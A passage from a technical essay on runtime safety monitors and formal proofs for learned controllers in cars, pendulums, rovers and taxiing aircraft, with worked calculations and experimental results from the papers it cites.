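- b_r, the least braking it achieves afterwards
- b_f, the hardest braking by the front car

Suppose the rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. It stops after v_f²/(2b_f). The rear car first spends the response time accelerating, which takes it v_rρ + ½aρ² further and raises its speed to v_r + aρ. From that speed it needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) to stop. RSS assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so once their speeds are equal the gap only shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. To avoid a collision, the rear car's total distance must not exceed the front car's stopping distance plus the initial gap:

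$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if this is negative.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², own braking of at least 4 m/s² and braking by the lead car of at most 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 40.4 \text{ m}.$$

At 20 m/s this is a gap of about two seconds, which is what many driving instructors recommend anyway.

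The 40.4 m has two parts. From 20 m/s the rear car needs 50 m to stop and the front car 25 m, so 25 m of the gap covers the difference in braking. The other 15.4 m covers the response time, in which the rear car travels 10.25 m and gains enough speed to lengthen its stopping distance by 5.1 m. A car 30 m behind can still stop in time if it brakes immediately, but not if it accelerates for another half second first. The monitor therefore has to trip before the gap gets that small, just as the tank's monitor had to trip before the liquid reached the rim.

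When the gap falls below d_min, RSS requires a "proper response" from the rear car. Its acceleration may not exceed a during the response time, and it must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safety proof is by induction over time. Each dangerous episode starts from a gap that was safe a moment earlier, the formula for d_min guarantees that the response ends the episode without contact, and the next episode again starts from a safe gap.

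In denser traffic, the car applies the rule to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works only if the rules are chosen so that they don't conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it could be required to speed up and to brake for the car ahead at the same time.

RSS has further rules for cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoidable accidents. The distance rule is the simplest, and theorem provers handle it well.

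### Proving the rule by machine

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the distance rule in KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking proofs about machines that combine software with physical motion. Its language is differential dynamic logic, in which a single program can contain both software steps and differential equations. A typical safety claim looks like this:

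$$\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe}$$

"Ctrl" is one decision by the controller, "plant" is the physical motion until the next decision, and the star means the two repeat any number of times. The square brackets mean "in every state that can result". The whole formula means that if the initial conditions hold, no sequence of decisions and motion leads to an unsafe state.

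The model gives the controller as much freedom as possible. At a safe distance, the rear car may choose any acceleration between its hardest braking and a. Below that distance, it must brake at b_r or harder, or stay still if it has already stopped. The proof covers every permitted choice, so, like the tank calculation, it holds for any controller whose commands stay within these limits.

A prover can't go through infinitely many rounds one at a time. The authors therefore supply a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, survives every round, and rules out a collision. In the same direction of travel, the invariant is that the rear car would stop no further along the road than the front car:

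$$x_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} \le x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

where x_r and x_f are the positions of the facing bumpers. For two cars at 20 m/s it requires a gap of 25 m. This is the edge of the safe set, and the monitor's limit of 40.4 m adds enough room to respond before the car reaches it. People usually have to help find such invariants, because no algorithm can decide every claim of this kind.

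Strauss and Mitsch also proved that d_min is the shortest safe starting distance. If the cars start even slightly closer, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision.

They proved a similar rule for two cars approaching each other in one lane. With the same numbers and both cars at 20 m/s, the required distance is about 131 m, assuming both drivers brake. If the other driver doesn't brake, no distance is long enough, because a moving car can hit a stationary one. The proof therefore guarantees safety only when both drivers follow the rule. It also leaves out sideways movement, which they leave to future work, and tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion much harder to handle.

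### A check on the action and a check on the physics

A proof about a model is useful on the road only if the car behaves like the model. ModelPlex, a method implemented in KeYmaera X, turns a proved model into arithmetic formulas that a computer can evaluate while the machine operates, and proves the formulas correct. Fulton and Platzer use two such formulas in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*.

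The controller monitor checks the chosen action before the car carries it out. For the distance rule, it accepts an action if the gap is at least d_min and the acceleration is within its limits, or if the car is braking at b_r or harder. Strauss and Mitsch tested the monitor in a simulation with a faulty rear car that kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, but nothing in the simulation acted on it, and the car hit the one ahead. A proper response to the alarm would still have prevented the crash.

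After each action, the model monitor checks whether the equations of motion could have produced the new state from the previous state and the action. For instance, if a car moving at speed *v* accelerates at a rate *a* for *t* seconds, its speed should change by *at* and it should travel *vt* + ½*at*².

The tank had no equivalent of this second check. A model monitor would have flagged a level that rose faster than the designers assumed, long before it reached the trip point. But a model monitor can't detect a departure from the model before it happens, which matters a great deal on a wet road.

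### Learning inside the proved limits

Fulton and Platzer combined the two checks with reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. As long as the model monitor finds no discrepancy, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. If the physics stops matching the model, the learner may choose any action. They reason that if the model is wrong, there is no good reason to prefer the actions it labels safe. That may be sensible for learning, but it is a strange choice for a safety mechanism. A conventional design would hand control to a fallback at that point.

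If the model is accurate, the system provably stays safe throughout training. A learner finds out what works partly by making mistakes, so a guarantee that began only after training would be of limited use to anyone training on real machines.

Their experiments used a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. The learner could brake, accelerate or hold its speed relative to the lead car. It used Q-learning, a basic method that stores an estimated value for every action in every state. After training, they ran each controller from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those in which even full braking could not have prevented a crash.

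| Controller | Training steps | Crashed | Lost the lead car | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| With monitors | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 1,000 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Without monitors | 100,000 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The theorem predicts the zero crashes with the monitors. The simulation matched the model exactly, so a crash would have meant a programming error. Steady following was also more common with the monitors, which suggests that the learner benefited from not spending time on crashes. But it's hard to draw conclusions about good learned controllers from these numbers, because neither controller had really learned to follow a car. After 100,000 training steps, the unmonitored controller still crashed from 82 percent of the starting states, and the monitored one lost the lead car from 96 percent.

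A second experiment deliberately made the model wrong by shifting the relative position of the cars by 2 units with a probability of 5 percent. The monitored controllers now crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, depending on how long they had trained, while the unmonitored ones still crashed from more than 10,500. When the probability was raised to 50 percent, the monitored controllers crashed from 41 starting states, or 34 if the learner was also rewarded for returning to situations that the model described correctly.

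This is graceful degradation for this kind of error. The shifts were small and came at random moments, most of which were harmless. An error in the assumed braking, however, has no effect until the car brakes hard, which is when the safety argument depends on the assumption being correct.

### A wet road and a hard-braking lead car

Suppose rain reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² and nothing else changes. The minimum distance becomes

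$$10.25 + \frac{21^2}{6} - 25 = 58.8 \text{ m}.$$

A monitor set for a dry road accepts every gap from 40.4 m upwards, so in the rain it permits gaps up to 18 m too short. If the worst case happens at 40.4 m, the rear car hits the stationary lead car at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). The rain would probably affect the lead car too. If its maximum braking also fell by a quarter, to 6 m/s², the required gap would be 50.4 m, still 10 m more than the monitor's minimum.

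The model monitor detects a wet road too late, because the wet surface reduces the strongest braking available but barely affects gentle braking. If the controller commands 1 m/s², the car slows at 1 m/s² on a wet or dry road, and the physics check passes. The check first finds a discrepancy when the controller commands 4 m/s² and the car slows at only 3 m/s². After half a second of braking from 21 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 19 m/s, but the car is moving at 19.5 m/s. The alarm is correct, but the brakes are already fully applied, so a fallback can't slow the car any faster.

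One solution is to include the uncertainty in the proof. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer give an example of a car that must stop before an obstacle while an unknown disturbance alters its acceleration. The proof holds for any disturbance up to a stated limit, and the controller may count only on the braking left after subtracting the largest disturbance. With nominal braking of 4 m/s² and a disturbance of up to 1 m/s², the following car would keep a gap of 58.8 m in all weather. This gap is safe for the wet road in the example but not for ice.

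Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also suggest using different parameters on wet roads, ice and snow. If the switch is prompt, the car can adjust easily. A car following at 40.4 m could slow to 18 m/s with gentle braking of 1 m/s² and be back at a safe distance in about 3 seconds if the lead car kept its speed. However, a trusted component must first recognise that the road is wet. This replaces the prediction premise with an observation premise, and how easy that is to meet depends on the sensors.

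Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) explain in *Safety in Autonomous Driving* that verification guarantees safety only within a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to operate. They propose run-time monitors that detect when a vehicle is about to leave this domain, and they consider the main difficulties to be obtaining good sensor models and keeping the rate of false alarms low.

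A car could also learn the road conditions as it drives. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaces the single model with a list of candidates. The controller may take only actions that are safe under every model on the list, and it drops any model that the observed motion contradicts. If one of the original candidates is accurate, the system stays safe. In another cruise-control simulation, every acceleration command was multiplied by an unknown factor that could change between training episodes. The method had no crashes in 1,000 episodes, while the earlier single-model method had 204.

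Any command reveals the unknown factor in that simulation, but gentle braking doesn't reveal how much friction is available. A car with candidate models of 3 and 4 m/s² would have to keep a gap of 58.8 m until it had braked hard enough to rule out the lower figure, which is risky with traffic behind. On ice both candidates would be wrong, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The lead car's braking is harder still to establish because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge, the rear car cannot know it in advance. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the required distance rises from 40.4 to 45.4 m, and a car following at 40.4 m would hit the lead car at about 6 m/s.

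This limits the claim that the proof covers any controller. A controller that always stays at the minimum distance is as safe as one that leaves more room only while the model's assumptions hold. Training that rewards short journey times may well produce a controller that follows as closely as the monitor permits, with no margin if an assumption is wrong. As with the tank, retraining could therefore raise the accident rate.

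### Does a worst-case rule make the car too cautious?

A rule that always prepares for the worst case may make a car drive too defensively. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take this objection seriously, because overly defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. In their extreme example, the lead car's braking has no upper limit, so the last term of the formula disappears and the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary. At 20 m/s, the required distance is then 65.4 m, or 3.3 seconds, which makes normal traffic flow impossible.

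Strauss and Mitsch proved that no shorter distance would be safe under the four assumptions, so anyone who finds the gap too long has to argue that one of them is too pessimistic. The RSS paper proposes that regulators set the assumed values. This would at least make the trade-off between safety and traffic flow public, but a lead car could still brake harder than the regulator's figure.

A more technical reply is to begin cautiously and relax the limits as the car measures its surroundings. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a rule for a whole family of models and leave some quantities as bounds to fill in during operation. In one example, a train must stop before a given point, but only loose bounds are known at first on how its acceleration responds to commands. As measurements tighten these bounds, the monitor permits later braking.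 A new measurement never makes the monitor forbid a state it previously permitted.

The experiment compared three versions of a reinforcement learner: one with no monitor, one with an adaptive monitor, and one with a monitor that kept its initial bounds. The return in the table is the average reward after training, so higher is better.

| Task | Return, no monitor | Return, adaptive monitor | Return, fixed monitor | Crashes in training, no monitor |
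|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on regular tracks | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither monitored version crashed in any task, during training or afterwards. The fixed monitor substantially reduced return, and in the bridge task it prevented the robot from learning to cross. The adaptive monitor recovered about half of the lost return on the hill and most or all of it elsewhere. This is good evidence that much of the caution comes from uncertainty about the surroundings rather than from monitoring itself, at least in small simulations where the models are correct.

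The aircraft task most resembles traffic because it includes another agent. The other aircraft either follows the same collision-avoidance system or might do anything, and the learner has to work out which. Once it identifies the other aircraft as compliant, it can use a gentler manoeuvre. Human drivers don't follow a common avoidance protocol with known rules, so a car has no equally clear way to decide that the driver ahead is harmless.

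The adaptive version also weakens the guarantee from certainty to a high probability, because a bound inferred from noisy measurements may be wrong. Feng and colleagues limit the total probability of such an error with a safety budget, and each inference uses up part of it. Outside the hill task, the budget was 10⁻⁷ per episode. If a car started a new episode every minute, this would allow up to 6 × 10⁻⁶ errors per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band for frequent demands. With a smaller budget, the monitor would relax more slowly.

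Changing conditions are a bigger problem. In the first example, the train's response to commands is constant, so a correct bound stays correct, but a bound on friction learned on dry asphalt becomes wrong when it starts to rain. The framework can handle some variation. For the irregular and regular tracks, the designers specify how quickly the slope can change with position, and the estimate of the slope becomes less precise as the train moves on. A similar rule for friction would need a limit on how quickly grip can change along a road, but a patch of ice can begin within a metre.

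The four case studies produced 32 proof obligations. Of these, 27 needed little or no human help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the others in under an hour. The monitors add at most 15 percent to the computing time of training. The integrity premise is therefore well supported for this kind of monitor, and the main difficulty is choosing a model that is true.

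### From the proved rule to a real car

Strauss and Mitsch report that Mobileye has used RSS as the basis for its self-driving car. Their proof is a strong independent check of the distance rule, but its model leaves out the car's sensors, planning software and brakes. The rule also takes the gap and both speeds as given, so an error in detecting the car ahead can make it fail even if the physics is right.

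Strauss and Mitsch translate a simple controller into Python and prove that the translation preserves safety, on the simplifying assumption that the computer calculates with exact real numbers. A large learned planner doesn't need such a proof if the controller monitor checks all its commands, but the monitor's code does, and so does the part of the system that brakes the car when the monitor rejects a command.

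The physical model needs evidence from a real vehicle. Fremont and colleagues tested an autonomous car's software in a scenario where a pedestrian hesitates while crossing the road. They ran over 1,000 simulations, found several dozen safety violations, and repeated selected cases on a test track with a real car and a robotic dummy. The track tests produced several unsafe runs and one collision. The simulations predicted well which situations were dangerous, but the paths of the simulated and real cars differed significantly. That level of agreement is useful for finding faults, but a proved distance rule needs much closer agreement, since at 20 m/s an error of 1 m/s² in the assumed braking changes the required gap by 18 m.

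## A learned pendulum and rover controller on a partitioned computer

The proofs for car following assume that the monitor runs on time and that nothing the controller does can alter it. Both assumptions are easy to believe when the controller and monitor run on separate computers. Many machines have space and power for only one computer, so the neural network and the monitor share a chip, its memory and often a sensor. The safety argument must then also justify the assumption that the controller cannot alter the monitor.

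Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two machines of this kind, described in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026). One balances a pendulum, and the other is a small rover that drives along a corridor. In each, a neural network controls the machine from one part of a chip, while a monitor and a simpler controller run in another part. They treat the network as untrustworthy by definition and don't try to verify it.

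### The Simplex architecture

The design follows Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994 for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. Engineers eventually have to try a new controller on the real machine, which a bug could wreck. Simplex therefore keeps a simple, well-understood controller ready as a backup. The new controller runs the machine only while the backup could still recover it, and a monitor switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. Sha later summarized the idea in the title of an article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

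Nesti and colleagues trace the later uses. In 1998 researchers applied Simplex to updating control software on a running system, in 2013 to protection against cyberattacks, and in 2020 to reinforcement learning. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, now propose it as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models. (Other variants protect perception instead of control.)

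The purpose has changed since 1994, when a controller under test would presumably either earn the engineers' trust or go back for repairs. A learned controller may never become more trustworthy than it was on its first day, so the monitor and the fallback have to stay reliable for as long as the machine is in use.

### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can return the machine to a safe resting state. Like the safe set for the tank, it does not depend on the learned controller.

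A one-dimensional example shows how to find it. Let x be the tilt of a pole, in suitable units, with

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x + u, \qquad |u| \le 1.$$

The term 2x makes the pole fall faster the further it leans, and u is the push from a motor. If the pole leans to the positive side, the strongest correction the fallback can apply is u = −1. The tilt then changes at the rate 2x − 1, which is negative only while x is below 0.5. By symmetry, the recoverable region is |x| < 0.5. At a tilt of 0.6, the pole keeps falling even with the motor at full power, so no controller can recover it.

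A real pendulum has more variables, and usually no formula describes its recoverable region, so engineers look for a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity V, calculated from the state, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path the machine takes under the fallback. If V decreases throughout the set of states where V < c, a machine that starts in this set can't leave it, because V would have to rise to c first. The set is therefore a safe part of the recoverable region, though not necessarily all of it.

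In the example, suppose the fallback commands u = −4x and the motor cuts off anything beyond ±1. For |x| up to 0.25 the motor can deliver the full command, and the tilt changes at the rate 2x − 4x = −2x. With V = x²,

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2x\,\frac{dx}{dt} = -4x^2,$$

which is negative everywhere except at the target. An engineer who stops here has certified |x| < 0.25, half of the true region. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the motor is at its limit and the fallback still works, but showing this takes a separate calculation. With one variable that calculation is a single line. With four it is much harder, so certified regions tend to be too small. The monitor then intervenes earlier than it needs to, which costs performance but not safety.

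### What a delay costs

As with the tank, the monitor has to act early, here before the tilt reaches 0.5, because some time passes between the last check that accepted the controller and the first command from the fallback. If the controller pushes the wrong way at full power (u = 1) for a time τ, a pole that starts at x₀ ends at

$$x(\tau) = \left(x_0 + \tfrac12\right)e^{2\tau} - \tfrac12.$$

For this to stay below 0.5, the monitor must act while

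$$x_0 < e^{-2\tau} - \tfrac12.$$

A delay of 0.1 s moves the boundary from 0.5 to 0.319, and a delay of 0.2 s moves it to 0.170. At about 0.35 s no boundary works, because even an upright pole could fall too far before the fallback gets control. The delay includes the monitor's sampling interval, so a monitor that checks every 0.1 s and needs another 0.1 s to switch has to use 0.170.

*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) presents software for proving that the sampling interval is short enough. The software searches for a case in which the machine passes through a forbidden state between two checks, and for a case in which the fallback fails to return the machine to low risk within a set number of checks. If a search is complete and finds no such case, the corresponding property holds.

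The car-following monitor has warning bands outside the minimum distance, each allowing one more sampling interval of response time. For the previous section's two cars at 20 m/s and an interval of 0.1 s, the required distance is 28.0 m for a response time of one interval, 31.1 m for two and 34.1 m for three. Each check the monitor gets wrong therefore uses up about 3 m.

At 0.1 s, the software proved in less than three minutes that a car approaching a pedestrian crossing cannot pass through a forbidden state undetected. For car following, the proof took about five minutes when the lead car never brakes harder than 2 m/s², but it did not finish within an hour for limits of 5 or 8 m/s². This gap is serious because the higher limits cover emergency braking, the main reason for keeping a distance.

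### Two partitions on one chip

Nesti and colleagues divide their chip with a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and gives each of several operating systems its own processor cores, memory and devices. One partition runs Linux and the neural network. The other reads the safety-related sensors, runs the monitor and the fallback, and drives the motors. Linux and the machine-learning libraries contain a lot of code not written to a safety standard, and their designers aimed for good average speed rather than a guaranteed worst-case speed. Partitioning lets engineers develop the two partitions to different integrity levels.

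Separate cores and memory areas prevent the network from overwriting the monitor's trip point, but the network could still slow the monitor down. The cores share a cache, which is a small, fast memory for recently used data. A network that reads millions of parameters can push the monitor's data out of the cache, and the monitor then has to fetch it from main memory over a connection that the cores also share. The hypervisor, CLARE, reduces this interference by reserving part of the cache and some memory bandwidth for each partition.

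On the pendulum, the network cannot access the sensors or the motor. The trusted side measures the state and puts it in a mailbox, then reads the network's command from a second mailbox and decides whether to pass it to the motor. Each mailbox holds only the latest message. The rover has two shared buffers, one for each direction, and only one side can write to each.

The tests don't show how much the cache and bandwidth protections contribute, because the paper reports no runs without them. The networks were also small. The pendulum network has 769 parameters, which fit in about 3 kilobytes and put hardly any pressure on a cache. The authors expect larger networks on hardware accelerators to need a careful timing analysis. Three of them disclose that they hold shares in Accelerat, the company that makes CLARE.

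### Balancing the pendulum

The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. Its state x consists of two angles and two angular speeds. The monitor calculates an "instability index",

$$x^{T}Px,$$

where P is a fixed matrix that the designers found by optimisation. The states with an index below 1 form an ellipsoid, a four-dimensional egg shape, that fits inside the fallback's recoverable region. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the fallback, a conventional linear controller. It returns control to the network only when the index has fallen below 0.1, to keep the two from alternating rapidly. Because the index grows with the square of the distance, 0.1 is about a third of the way from the upright position to the edge.

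The authors checked the ellipsoid by simulating the fallback from many points on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 percent. They found no point from which it failed, but they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

The monitor runs every 2 ms and calculates the index in less than half a microsecond. It also checks whether the network's latest command has arrived, so a delay in Linux causes an ordinary switch to the fallback. In 10,000 measurements, the trip from the trusted side through Linux and the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. The control period is 4 ms, so the slowest trip met the deadline by 0.02 ms. No command was late, but if the measurements are independent, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 commands are late. At 250 commands a second, that would allow one late command about every 13 seconds.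 These late commands should not topple the pole, but each would be a demand on the fallback.

To test the switch, the researchers pushed the pendulum hard. The network drove it towards instability, the monitor switched to the fallback, and the fallback brought the pole back before the network took over again. The paper shows one such recovery in detail but doesn't give a count of pushes and failures, so readers can't calculate the coverage.

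The monitor checks the present state, but its own theory requires it to predict the next state and check that, because a wrong command could carry the pole from inside the ellipsoid to beyond the true recoverable region before the next check. The monitor omits the prediction because computing time was short and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region. The paper reports that the omission never caused a failure.

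The one-dimensional example shows why this can work. A monitor that trips at the certified 0.25, when the true edge is 0.5, can tolerate a full push in the wrong direction for 0.14 s, even though its design makes no allowance for delay. With a delay of 0.2 s, the same monitor can't keep the pole from falling. The pendulum's delay is only a few milliseconds and probably well within its hidden margin, but the paper doesn't give the size of that margin. An engineer who later replaced the ellipsoid with a larger and more accurate region would use up some of the margin, perhaps without noticing.

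### Driving the rover

The rover can travel at about 3 m/s, and in the tests it drove through a laboratory corridor about 20 m long and 2 m wide. A laser scanner (lidar) returns up to 300,000 points every 0.1 s, and the trusted side reduces them to three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. The wheels slip on the corridor floor, which makes braking hard to model, so three zones around the rover, defined by experiment, replace a formula for the recoverable region. The fallback limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the inner zone it stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue.

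In one test of the front zones, the rover drove towards an obstacle at close to full speed and stopped in time. In another, a cardboard box was thrown in front of it during a normal run, and the stop command came within 0.1 s. At 3 m/s the rover covers 30 cm in that time, before it begins to brake. The zones are valid for this floor, and a more slippery floor would require larger ones.

The argument for the side zones is weaker. Zones large enough for full speed would have caused many unnecessary stops in such a narrow corridor, so the paper uses smaller ones. It justifies this by noting that the network's last layer cannot output a speed above 1 m/s. But that limit is a property of the untrusted controller, like a maximum filling rate taken from the tank's logs.

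Another of their tests happens to break the assumption. To imitate a cyberattack, they used the partition with internet access to double the network's output. The rover travelled at up to 2 m/s and weaved from side to side, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. The zones limited its speed several times, and it reached the end of the corridor without a collision or an emergency stop. This is encouraging, but it is only one run and does not replace a calculation for the sides at full speed.

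The rover also needed a much larger trusted partition. The pendulum's monitor runs on one core under a small real-time operating system, while the rover's monitor runs on two cores under a reduced version of Linux with ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. ROS 2 reportedly sometimes behaved unexpectedly. A hypervisor protects the monitor from the network's faults but not from faults in the monitor's own partition, so the integrity premise is considerably weaker for the rover.

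### What the network and the monitor still share

The rover's network controls steering and speed using the same three lidar distances as the monitor. The camera only detects a code at the end of the corridor. Nesti and colleagues leave sensor faults out of their study and argue that a missed obstacle would typically imply a malfunction or an attacker who feeds the sensor false signals. A glass door is a counterexample, because much of the laser light can pass through it. The network may then drive towards the door while the monitor measures a clear corridor. As with foam in the tank, no component is broken, but here the observation premise fails for the network and the monitor at once. A second lidar of the same type would probably miss the door too, while an ultrasonic sensor would probably detect it.

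The network and its monitor can fail together if they share design assumptions. The pendulum's designers trained the network in a simulator and calculated the monitor's ellipsoid from equations of motion. If the simulator and the equations contain the same wrong value for the pole's mass, the network may learn to operate in exactly the states the monitor wrongly accepts.

A learned monitor can share training data with the controller in the same way. Nesti and colleagues mention neural networks as a way to estimate recoverable regions, and advise certifying them before use. If engineers train such a monitor on the controller's data, both may fail in situations missing from the data.

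Zheng and colleagues point out that uncertainty and assumptions can get lost wherever one component passes information to another. A hypervisor can deliver a distance of 2.0 m quickly and without corruption, but the receiving program cannot determine from the number alone how large the error might be or how old the measurement is. They recommend that designers specify both for every such interface, and the conditions under which the value is reliable.

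### Dropping tasks when time runs short

Fixed partitions waste processor time because the monitor's core is idle for much of each period. Mixed-criticality scheduling, which goes back to work by Steve Vestal, lets important and less important tasks share a core more closely. The operating system uses two estimates of how long an important task takes, an optimistic one and a very cautious one.

Suppose a monitor and its fallback usually need 2 ms in every 10 ms, but can need up to 5 ms, and a learned controller on the same core needs 6 ms. The tasks normally fit, taking 8 ms in total, but in the worst case they would need 11 ms. So when the monitor runs past 2 ms, the operating system drops the learned controller and gives the monitor the rest of the time. The learned controller can also overrun. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era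 of AI* that large models may exceed their time limits.

*A New Perspective on Criticality* (Rheinfels, Gaukler and Ulbrich, 2023), a paper for the real-time systems conference ECRTS, explains why this scheme suits control tasks badly. The operating system chooses the mode based on running times, but the urgency of a control task depends on the physical state of the machine. Their example is a drone that must stay within 1 m of its planned position. Near the centre in calm air, its controller can miss several turns without harm. Near the edge, with a gust carrying the drone outwards, it must not miss any. Every task may be on time in both situations, so a scheduler that uses only timing would treat them alike.

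Some schedulers instead guarantee that the controller runs often enough to keep the machine stable. A stable machine returns to its target once disturbances stop, but stability does not limit how far they can push it in the meantime. Rheinfels and colleagues simulated a simple moving mass whose controller ran only at every fifth step. The system was provably stable, but under disturbances chosen to do as much damage as possible, it left its permitted range in all 100 runs.

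They propose that the operating system keep track of a single number v, an upper limit on how far the machine can be from its target. At each step

$$v_{k+1} = \rho v_k + \beta,$$

where β covers the worst disturbance and ρ depends on whether the controller runs. In one of their examples ρ is 0.94 with the controller and 1.07 without it, β is 0.004, and v must not exceed 1. The operating system can skip the controller as long as v is at most 0.933, because one more step without control then still ends within the limit. If the controller has been running for a while, v has settled at about 0.07, and the operating system can skip about 30 steps in a row.

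A version that also uses sensor readings ran the controller in 15 to 20 percent of the steps under mild disturbances and in about 45 percent under the damaging ones. It kept the system within its range in all 100 runs. The simplest form of the calculation takes ten processor cycles per step, so computing time is no obstacle.

The method assumes that the machine and its controllers are linear, which a neural network is not. An engineer could treat the network's commands as a disturbance of limited size, as in the pole example, but the operating system would then have to allow for the worst possible command at every step. This makes the method more useful for deciding when the fallback needs processor time than for scheduling the network.

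### Regions that change with the situation

A region certified once has to be valid in every situation, which is another reason it tends to be small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the region while the machine runs. Its delivery robot follows a path along a pavement and must stay within 1 m of it. Whether the robot can recover depends on how the path bends. A robot to the left of the path recovers more easily if the path turns left than if it turns right.

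Before deployment, the authors divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and certify a region for each, which takes a laptop about 100 minutes per fallback. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates which curvatures it could meet during a recovery and accepts a state only if it lies in the regions for all of them. This takes 0.028 ms on average and took at most 4.13 ms in 81,749 decisions, within a control period of 50 ms. The larger region adds an observation premise, that the monitor estimates the curvature correctly. The paper notes that its method of smoothing out noise can underestimate a sharp bend.

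They also combine two fallbacks, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that returns the robot to the path sooner. In simulation, the monitor intervened at an average of 0.41 m from the path with the slower fallback alone and 0.44 m with both, so adding the faster fallback let the learned controller stray only slightly farther.

The more important result concerns the prediction that Nesti and colleagues left out. The robot's monitor predicts where the controller's current command would take the robot and checks that state. In a simulation that matched the model exactly, predicting one control period ahead (0.05 s) kept the robot within 1 m in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot the authors injected faults into the steering while it drove in circles, with these totals over all fallbacks and curvatures:

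| Prediction | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The certified regions were correct for the model, but the model leaves out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. The longer prediction compensates for these effects by making the monitor intervene earlier. Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial and error, and they hope to replace this tuning with a proof that includes the missing effects. Until then, the margin applies only to this robot at the speeds they tested. The 70 interventions without a violation in the last row show, with 95 percent confidence, only that coverage is above about 96 percent.

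All three violations at 0.5 s happened with the two fallbacks combined. According to the paper, they occurred when the monitor switched straight to the faster fallback during a recovery. Adding the second fallback therefore gained a little room but introduced a new way to fail.

In the final test, a neural network trained on recordings of a human operator drove the robot around an urban track three times. The monitor intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. The prediction was set to 0.6 s, between the 0.5 s that had failed in the circle tests and the 0.75 s that had not.

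## A neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

The rover's monitor used the same lidar as its network, so one glass door could mislead both. A network is easier to monitor on an airport taxiway, because it can follow the painted centreline by camera while the monitor gets the aircraft's position from GPS. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, demonstrated this idea on Deep Taxi, Boeing's platform for autonomous taxiing, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains the design. The standard it is based on and the aviation authorities' plans for AI have both changed since then.

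### The network and its invariant

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes TaxiNet, Boeing's neural network for taxiing aircraft. The network takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller uses these two numbers to steer, so if the network's estimate is wrong, the aircraft steers the wrong way.

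Airborne software normally has to satisfy DO-178C, a standard under which developers show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. To find unintended functions, they check which parts of the code their tests exercise. Developers learn little from this check on a neural network such as the one in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), because nearly every image goes through the same multiplications with the same two million or more parameters.

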